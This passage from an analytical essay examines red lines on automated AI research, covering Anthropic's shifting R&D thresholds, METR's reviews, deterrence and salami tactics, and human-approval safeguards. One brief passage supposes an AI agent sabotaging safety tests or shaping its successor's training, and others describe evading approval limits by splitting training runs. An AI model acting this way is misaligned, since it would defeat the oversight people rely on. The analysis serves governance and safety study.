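Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a laboratory needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra thinks the labour speedup may be about 10 after several months of this, but accepts that it could be substantially more or less. At a speedup of 10, every researcher at Anthropic would do ten days of work each calendar day.

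If researchers who work ten times faster build a better AI sooner, that AI will speed them up further, and the next model will come sooner still. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but their emoji votes are weak evidence. The estimate fits less well with what is known about how the staff work. By Amdahl's law, a labour speedup of 10 means that people spend at most six minutes on research that used to take them an hour. In August, AI led only about a quarter of the company's measured research tasks, and people closely directed most of the rest. The speedup could still have been 10 if directing takes very little time or if a great deal changed by October. Otherwise, the labour speedup was smaller than Cotra thinks, and something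 else contributed more to the doubling.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of the recent progress may have come because improvements had become easier to find. Extra computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli proposes as a factor, would also reduce the labour speedup needed to produce the doubling. The doubling would still be real under either explanation, but the case that it must compound would be weaker.

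Compounding also requires that a shortage of computing power not hold research back. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the result counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows too. He finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace, but the result does not test this view. Some improvements to algorithms may also appear only in very large training runs, so faster researchers could not discover them on small models.

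If Davidson's cap is real, the last steps towards full automation may add much less speed than Amdahl's law suggests, because chips rather than people would limit research. A laboratory that removed its last few researchers would then cross the red line without doing research much faster than it had the month before.

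## What happened when companies neared their own automation thresholds

The limits that AI companies have set for themselves are the nearest thing to a real test of a red line on automated research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks that call for further precautions when a model has certain abilities. Unlike a red line, a company's threshold for AI R&D is one the company expects to cross one day, but it poses the same practical problem. Somebody has to decide whether a laboratory that automates a little more of its work each month has reached the limit.

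Anthropic is a good case to follow, because it had to make that decision twice in 2026 and METR reviewed its reasoning both times.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

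The first version had no threshold for AI R&D. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and has redrawn it several times since.

| Version | What Anthropic did to the AI R&D threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it into full automation of entry-level research and dramatic acceleration of progress |
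| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy, with wording about AI doubling the pace of progress |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the threshold more closely after readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, a concern close to that of MAIM's proponents. Of these fields, Anthropic currently assesses only AI R&D.

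The company crosses the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that its pace doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have brought in two, not making researchers twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, extra computing power and better algorithms each used to triple a model's effective training every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that pace would bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means achieving that gain in one year.

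In its July revision, Anthropic settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided this should not count. The pace must now be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

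Anthropic's reason for the revision is that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that AI could take over most of a laboratory's research without crossing the second part of the threshold, if improvements were getting harder to find at the same time.

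### What crossing it would require

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would halt training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

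The policy makes the same argument at greater length. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

What remains is mostly a list of precautions that the company plans to have ready by the time its models reach the AI R&D threshold:

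- It will complete ambitious projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
- Its own staff will become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
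- It will publish risk reports on all this and submit them to at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects, so some of this work began before the company said it had reached the threshold. But after reading the August risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was not close to finishing the list, and that finishing it would not be enough.

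Crossing the threshold can still commit Anthropic to a delay, but only in narrow circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it promises to hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it promises to wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when the race is close and some competitors are careless. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

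Anthropic's most demanding measures appear only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. One is to ensure that even a malicious insider with full access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic faced its first difficult decision over Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in February 2026. It asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, known inside the company as an L4. Anthropic reasoned that if AI could not replace the most junior researchers, it could not automate research as a whole.

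A test can rule out an ability only while models still fail it. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by then, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show the limits of their ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail the survey, whose crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

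That answer covers too wide a range of probabilities to be reassuring. Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. If all 16 people had seen a 40 per cent chance that the model would soon meet the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met it.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of the updated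 one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only move the result towards lower risk. Anyone who had rated the model too low had no similar occasion to reconsider. METR considered this a minor problem. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

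The survey's wording may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. The threshold was named in the title, staff read in the first line that their answers would be a main input in ruling it in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, a larger sample and a lowest answer option nearer to 1 per cent. It also recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of change, such as its algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

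METR's more basic objection, which no improvement to the survey would have met, was that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. Progress could become massively faster while people still chose the direction of research, if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results. A red line at fully autonomous research would miss this acceleration too.

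METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Most of the evidence that settled the matter came after Anthropic had released the model. METR sent Anthropic the finished versions of its review on 27 April. By then the company had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

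Anthropic had itself warned that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next risk report, in August 2026, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, then the best model the company sold. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so nobody could wait to see how the public used it, as METR had done with Opus 4.6.

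Anthropic still thought its models could not replace all its researchers. To help judge this, it used a new test called CoBench, which measured how often a model could find the root cause of technical problems that staff had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which left more room for improvement. By Mowshowitz's account, the company thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 54.8. The newer Mythos 5 scored only 50.3, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

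Anthropic chose both the problems and the score of 85. A model could reach that score and still be poor at deciding what to study, or miss it and still be able to run most of the laboratory. The score helps track improvement, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a model has met the first part of the threshold.

Mowshowitz also notes that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say the models might fully replace junior employees within several months. The February survey was meant to rule out this ability. But the July policy had no separate threshold for entry-level work, only one for replacing the entire research staff, so the old threshold no longer applied as the company's models approached it.

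The second part of the threshold, the doubling of pace, was less clear-cut. In the public report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations had stopped registering improvements. Outside evaluators had similar trouble. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models that November and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

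The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

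In Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain, an acceleration of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at an acceleration of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two, as the wide uncertainty in METR's later estimate shows. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly reported Anthropic's best guess, but it gave the impression that the limit was still some way off. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

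In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after the date the August report covered, and needed access to the private report and much other confidential data to make this assessment.

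### How early the early warning is

Both conclusions can be true because Anthropic treats a doubled pace as a possible early warning of the danger, not as proof that it has arrived. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes the danger as a self-reinforcing cycle that multiplies effective training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

At the ninefold pace in the policy's example, a thousandfold gain is a little over three years of progress, and a ten-billionfold gain is about ten and a half years, close to the decade of progress in one year that Hendrycks and colleagues used to illustrate a recursion. The thousandfold gain is much closer to the threshold, since a laboratory that has already doubled its pace would need to speed up by only about another 50 percent to achieve it within a year. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right,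 the warning could come well before the worst case that worries Anthropic and only shortly before the mildest.

At about the time METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who quoted the filing, thought Anthropic had already met it.

The filing sounds more urgent than the August report. Three months of further progress may explain the change, as may the difference in readers. A company can be sued for playing down a known risk to investors, but it has some reason to sound reassuring when writing about the safety of its own models. Either way, a foreign government that followed only the risk reports would have learned less than one that also read the prospectus.

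Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who agreed with much of METR's assessment, is also the company's responsible scaling officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. He replied publicly that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". That answer is honest but awkward, because the company's obligations depend on whether the speedup is above a factor of 2.

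Approaching the threshold did not slow Anthropic down either. Axios reported in August that the company was not broadly slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

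### Better definitions or easier ones

Anthropic may have changed its threshold simply because it learned more. Nobody had seen AI automate AI research when the company wrote its first definition in 2024, and "significantly advance AI development" could describe almost any useful coding tool. When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, it said it was keeping what had worked over more than two years and improving what had not. It made the April change after readers pointed out unclear language, and it records every revision in a public changelog.

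The later wording has not obviously helped Anthropic avoid the threshold, either. The July version is harder to meet because it requires a doubling compared with the company's own past, rather than with a world without AI tools. METR still found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also showed METR the private report and let it publish that conclusion, which a company trying to hide a crossing would be unlikely to do. Even Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of such changes, thought the new wording on AI R&D was harder to parse but fine.

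The company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons gives more cause for suspicion. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help to such people but did not meet the new threshold. The rewording may well have changed whether the models met the threshold, though the new definition may also describe the real danger better, as the company maintains.

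Even when a company revises a threshold sincerely, the timing is a problem. People notice the faults in a definition when they have to apply it, which is when a model is close to the limit. The company then finds good reasons to redraw the line just when that is convenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have found those reasons persuasive otherwise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month that it was relying on 16 employees to rule out that a model had reached its AI R&D threshold. No public evidence shows that one caused the other.

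Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, companies will generally change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically within the rules, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. But he objects that such companies are using judgement where they had promised to follow a rule. The point of committing to a response in advance was to protect the decision from the pressures of the moment.

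Most of the changes to the AI R&D threshold were probably made in good faith, but that does little to make the threshold a reliable commitment. A company that honestly revises its definition each time a model comes near it can reach automated research without ever violating the commitment.

### A promise to oneself and a threat from a rival

Anthropic writes the threshold, gathers the evidence, decides whether it has crossed and faces the consequences if it has. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not asked for one. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

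Outside reviewers help, but the company sets the terms of their work. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. In November, it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's accompanying assessment.

A party moving towards a red line cannot rewrite a rival's threat in this way. If Beijing had warned in the spring that it would respond when an American laboratory doubled its pace, Anthropic's July revision would not have changed what Beijing meant by doubling. Beijing would also have had no commercial reason to hope that the figure was 1.97, just short of doubling. It might well have overestimated the pace, since rivals tend to overestimate each other's ambitions.

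Beijing would have had much worse evidence, however. Unless its spies had obtained the private report, it could have read in August only that the factor was not yet 2. Even METR, with months of access, could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, and Beijing would have learned of this view in November, without most of the data behind it.

A mistaken judgment by a state would also do far more damage than one by Anthropic. A state that sabotages a laboratory too soon may start a war over a measurement error, whereas if Anthropic declares too soon that it has crossed its threshold, it brings forward precautions it was already planning and perhaps submits to another review. A government would therefore want to be much surer than Anthropic needs to be. Anthropic judged that it had not yet crossed the threshold, even though it had little to lose from caution and had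 the best evidence about its own research.

A rival state's threat has one advantage over a company's promise in that it could apply to every laboratory in the country at once. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because its competitors had made no binding pledge of their own. If they all faced the same threat, no company would have to fear that stopping at the red line would give a domestic competitor the lead.

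## Whether gradual automation is a salami tactic

A deterrent threat from abroad could apply to every laboratory in a country and still fail as Spain's hold on Florida did, through losses that each seemed too small to fight over. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass lists four features of the tactic: an enduring rivalry, faits accomplis, a limit on the size of each one, and the prospect of more. AI research involves such a rivalry, at least between the United States and China, and it is advancing in small steps with more to come. It is harder to say whether the steps are faits accomplis, because a fait accompli is a deliberate move that takes something from somebody.

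### Companies with reasons of their own

Companies hand research to AI because it saves time and money, and each handover creates a reason for the next. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, of which people spend five writing code, three checking it and two deciding what to do next. If AI takes over the coding and needs almost no time, the experiment takes five days. Checking now takes up 60% of the time, up from 30%, so it becomes the obvious thing to automate next. Once AI does the checking too, only the two days of human decisions remain.

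Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies to full automation. Each step speeds up the work more than the last, so a company gives up more and more by keeping people involved. Competition adds to the pressure because companies expect that the first to use AI to build better AI could turn an early advantage into a lasting one. This process can happen without anyone involved having thought about a foreign government.

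The dates support the view that automation has so far been drift rather than a salami tactic. In October 2024, Google announced that AI was generating a quarter of its new code. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM five months later, so companies can't have chosen those early steps to stay under a red line that nobody had yet proposed. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments were not yet operating on MAIM's principles. Companies would have taken the same steps even if nobody had been trying to deter them.

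Gradual automation that nobody planned can look deliberate from abroad, though. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons were commercial. Researchers mentioned protecting a competitive advantage in 12 of the 25 transcripts, and in ten they mentioned that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. A foreign intelligence service that found a powerful model hidden inside a company might suspect a state plan, even if the company was only hiding it from its competitors.

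A government can also exploit steps it never ordered. In 1817 a private force under the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor seized Amelia Island from Spain, and American leaders privately welcomed it. After another band of outsiders took over the island, President Monroe sent troops to expel them and declared Spanish authority in Florida extinct. MIRI's essay suggests that something similar could happen with AI, because a government may let its companies continue for fear that intervening would spoil its chance of winning.

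A deterrer loses the same amount whether a company or a general staff planned the steps, but the planner's motive affects what the deterrer can learn by waiting. In the slice model, the deterrer learned more about the mover's aims with each slice. A company under pressure from bottlenecks would take the next step even if it had no wish to dominate anybody, so the deterrer learns little about the company's aims from that step. The deterrer would do better to ask what could make the company stop.

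The motive also affects who has to hear the threat. Sabotage would wreck a commercial plan as thoroughly as a strategic one, so the threat can deter a company, but only if its managers take it seriously or their government makes them do so.

### A deterrer that is automating too

In AI, each side is advancing while trying to deter the other, whereas Spain was not taking American forts when the United States was taking Spanish ones. American companies have automated much of their research, and Chinese companies are presumably doing the same, although they publish far less about it. If Washington threatened to sabotage Chinese laboratories once AI led a quarter of their research, Beijing could reply that Anthropic had passed that level in August 2026 and make the same threat in return.

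A state that wants its rival to slow down may therefore have to slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument about mutual deterrence in general, predicting that it would slow both sides, whereas a race would speed them up. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. But Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

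Each side also has less to punish when both take the same step. Spain lost Mobile when the United States took it, but China loses nothing directly when an American laboratory automates its code review. Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. A commenter defending MAIM makes the same point beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. If this is right, two rivals could each take nine matching steps and end up about as secure as they began.

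Matching steps stop being harmless when one side takes them later and research speeds up sharply. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in early 2025. If full automation made the leader's research ten times as fast, then by the time a rival six months behind had also fully automated, the leader would have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If its research had only doubled in speed, that progress would have taken one year at the old pace. China might tolerate a one-year gap but not a five-year gap.

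Some states have no AI industry to protect. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state in this position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Losing control of an AI would also endanger a rival, however close behind it was. But China could hardly punish the United States for running that risk while its own laboratories were running it too.

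The United States and China can't easily threaten each other over steps that both have taken, because each would be objecting to something it has done itself. A believable threat has to concern a level of automation that neither has reached, and fewer such levels remain each time both countries automate further.

### What the mover keeps

A laboratory can reverse an automated step far more easily than an army can give back a province. In an afternoon, it could withdraw its agents' permission to launch experiments and put people back in charge of approving them. But it would keep the better model the agents had helped to build, and its staff would still know which jobs agents can do alone. It could also restore the permission just as quickly.

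Sabotage has a similar limit. As MIRI's essay points out, developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to the last good version. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes there, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both keep advancing, only more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, as the essay admits, and a game can only reflect its players' assumptions about how much damage sabotage does.

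Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, hope to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better. Sabotage that only delays a project may be enough for that purpose, but the deterring state would have to be ready to act more than once.

Unlike territory such as Crimea, an AI model can be used by two countries at once, which helps the deterrer because it can take a copy. Wildeford and Delaney think that stolen models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney notes in the later review that a copy is less useful to a country with fewer chips. Delaney also suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military work, which would make them less of a threat to China.

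### A large last step

The original slice model spread the stake of 100 evenly, so the deterrer would lose more by responding (30) than by accepting any single slice. The result changes if most of the stake lies in full automation, for example if the deterrer loses 2 at each of the first nine steps and 82 at the last.

The deterrer still lets the first nine steps pass and loses 18 in total. At the last step, however, it would lose 30 by responding but prevent a loss of 82, and the mover can work this out too. If the mover believes the threat, it stops after nine steps. The deterrer has then lost less than it would have by responding once, and it never had to guess the mover's plans.

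Hendrycks and Khoja have roughly this situation in mind, because they treat the recursion itself as the most likely route to dominance. MIRI's essay predicts a smooth speedup, which fits equal slices better. Much of the dispute over salami tactics is therefore about where the stake lies.

Even if it lies mostly in the last step, the earlier steps matter if they make the last one harder to stop, for instance by hiding it. Responding is worthwhile once the deterrer is about 37 per cent sure that it is looking at the last step (0.37 × 82 is just over 30), so it does not need proof. But if each handover looks like the one before, the deterrer may see no sign of the last step at all.

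The table shows how much this matters when the threat does not deter the mover. The deterrer must either respond at the first step or wait for the last, and a mover with limited aims stops after the first step.

| Chance of catching the last step in time | Loss from waiting if the mover goes all the way | How sure of this the deterrer must be to respond at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | 61% |
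| 75% | 61 | 47% |
| 50% | 74 | 39% |
| 25% | 87 | 33% |
| 0% | 100 | 29% |

A deterrer that can rely on its spies has good reason to wait, but one that expects to miss the last step has nearly as much reason to act early as in the original model, where it needed to be 22 per cent sure before acting.

Gradual automation may also shorten the warning. A company that has already installed the chips, deployed the agents and given them access to its training runs can take the last step by removing a few people from the approval process. MIRI's essay describes this "breakout" distance as extremely short, and a line at full automation as the latest point at which anyone could possibly react. If the 82 builds up evenly over the year after the crossing, and a response saves only the part still to come, responding is worthwhile for about seven and a half months. If the 82 builds up within a month,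 it is worthwhile for only 19 days.

The deterrer's losses from responding may rise as well. If each of the first nine steps adds 6 to them, they reach 84 by the last step, and the deterrer does better to give up the 82. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a state could raise these losses by hardening and dispersing its computing, or by threatening all-out retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening uses resources that would otherwise go into research, and that a rival which hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is a good answer to deliberate hardening, but a weaker one to changes made for non-military reasons, such as an economy's growing dependence on its data centres, which would make an attack on them more escalatory.

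If sabotage only delays the mover, the deterrer can afford two responses, at a total cost of 60, but not a third.

The last step could be worth less than 30, in which case the argument for waiting fails. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled well before full automation. If a shortage of computing power then limited what full automation could add, the last step might be worth only 20, and the original problem would return.

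How much is at stake in each step also depends on what a government fears. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger of losing control does not require recursive self-improvement and could begin today. An AI agent whose goals differ from its developers' intentions could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successor while people still do part of the work. A government that mainly fears an AI nobody controls therefore has more at stake in the earlier steps than one that mainly fears a rival's dominance, which can reasonably concentrate on the last step.

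### Four hard cases

Suppose that AI does all of a laboratory's research and one employee approves everything unread. Whether this is a recursion depends on whether that approval counts as human work. Some existing wording would permit this arrangement. Field and colleagues quote a consensus statement from Beijing under which no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval", a condition the employee's unread approvals would meet.

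Meaningful review would be hard to sustain at such a pace. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a thirtyfold speedup in development could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. If review hours stayed the same, work that used to get eight hours of review would get 16 minutes.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that could settle the matter: plant flawed proposals among the AI's suggestions and count how many the human reviewer rejects. American airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto live X-ray feeds. A reviewer who approved every planted flaw would be contributing nothing, and the laboratory would effectively be running a recursion. But Pistillo and colleagues' own definition of a complete handover would not cover this case, because it requires that no human authorises anything. Hendrycks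 and Khoja would probably say the laboratory had crossed the red line, since they think a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation clearly warrants disruption. Their critics could fairly ask how a foreign government would know that the reviewer was approving proposals without reading them.

Automation is harder to measure when a project is split among several companies. Suppose one company automates the design of experiments, another the coding and training, and a third the testing of finished models. Each task is a third of the work, and each company keeps people on the other two. All three can truthfully report that they have automated a third of their research, although the automated parts together form a complete cycle. The definition of a recursion covers AI R&D regardless of who does it, so the three companies are together running one if models pass between them without human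 work.

Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor their critics judge this case directly. Delaney comes closest, acknowledging that treating the United States as a single actor is a simplification when private companies make many of the key decisions. Splitting the project would also make it harder to sabotage. MIRI's essay notes that hardware of different kinds under different operators is difficult to attack. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The split might still be innocent, because companies often buy services from one another. It would look more like a tactic if it made the work slower or more expensive and had no other purpose.

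A laboratory that stops at 99 per cent automation has not crossed the line, and what it gains depends on the work it leaves to people. If they decide when to start each large training run, they can still stop the process. But if they only write the documentation, AI can build its successor without waiting for them, so the laboratory has evaded the line and the first condition on MIRI's checklist fails. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because in their account states disrupt any project they perceive as an imminent threat, so stopping at 99 per cent would not guarantee the laboratory's safety.

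It would also be strange for a company to stop at 99 per cent automation, because the pressure to remove bottlenecks is strongest when only a little human work remains. A company that stays there for long has probably met a technical obstacle or is obeying an order to stop.

If an AI company is following its government's orders, and the government is watching a rival's red line, then someone is planning the steps strategically, unlike in ordinary automation. Delaney expects that the United States "may use salami-slicing tactics", though the example given is a slow increase in computing capacity and the size of training runs, not automation. An order to stay under the line is weak evidence of such a tactic, because a government that gives it is doing what the rival asked. It becomes a salami tactic when the government uses the room below the line to make the gains the rival wanted to prevent,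 for example by having its companies add thousands of agents every month while the same dozen people remain nominally in charge.

Maass recommends holding states responsible for the private parties they sponsor, which would deprive the government of the excuse that Madison used for his agents in Florida. The rival would first have to show that the government gave the companies an order. It might never see a written order, but it could notice that competing companies all stopped at the same level even though each stood to gain by going further. It would then have to rule out a domestic safety law, which could produce the same pattern.

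## Lines that are harder to pass by small steps

A red line at full automation lets a mover automate much of its research without crossing the line, and gives outsiders little to watch. Scientists, governance researchers and one company's chief executive have suggested other places for a line: at a decision that only people may take, at a measured share or speed, at the chips and data centres that research needs, or at a compulsory wait before a new model helps to build the next. A mover could approach any of these lines by small steps, but some would be harder to approach this way than others. They also differ in what a foreign government could see and in how much harmless work they would stop.

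### Decisions that only people may take

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line on AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the line would forbid such improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring assistance as well as approval matters, because an employee who approves every proposal without reading it gives hardly any assistance. But Clymer and colleagues concede that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

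In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham made a broader appeal for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Governments could sign such a principle without agreeing on which decision would violate it.

Clymer and colleagues tried to be more specific. At a two-day workshop, 20 experts from several countries broadly agreed on two thresholds. A laboratory reaches the first, which could be called the "layoff" threshold, when giving up its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second, the "rapid improvement" threshold, when its agents can bring an AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. The agents must be able to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that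 leading developers use for training at the time. An AI has catastrophic capabilities if it can disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

A laboratory could escape a line at full automation by keeping a few staff to approve things, but it could not escape the rapid improvement threshold that way, because the definition already allows for a few staff. But somebody has to judge what the agents could do in a year, and Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement will ever happen.

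They also call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and attach precautions to them. Before the layoff threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. Before the rapid improvement threshold, developers should be able to keep well-funded thieves from stealing their software. They should also promptly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, though this would not inform rival governments.

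Pistillo and colleagues come closer to an enforceable line. They want companies to list the decisions they will never hand over to AI. Their candidates include approving a costly pre-training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not yet said which.

A red line based on which decisions are reserved for people is harder to pass by small steps than one based on a percentage, because the rules either require a person's authorisation or they don't. But the activity that needs authorisation can still be split into smaller parts. Suppose people must approve any training run that costs more than $10 million. AI agents could start twelve runs of $9 million each and spend $108 million without approval. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how much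 computing power agents may use at their own discretion, and a limit on that total would prevent this.

Their test with planted flawed proposals has a similar weakness, because its score can fall gradually. Reviewers might reject 45 of 50 planted proposals one year, 38 the next and 30 the year after, and no particular drop would show that human control had ended. The only natural place to draw a line is where reviewers reject flawed proposals no more often than sound ones, because their judgement then adds nothing. The scores may also overstate how well reviewers usually do, since people who suspect a test behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues know of no company that has published a comparable test of the people who review flagged agent activity.

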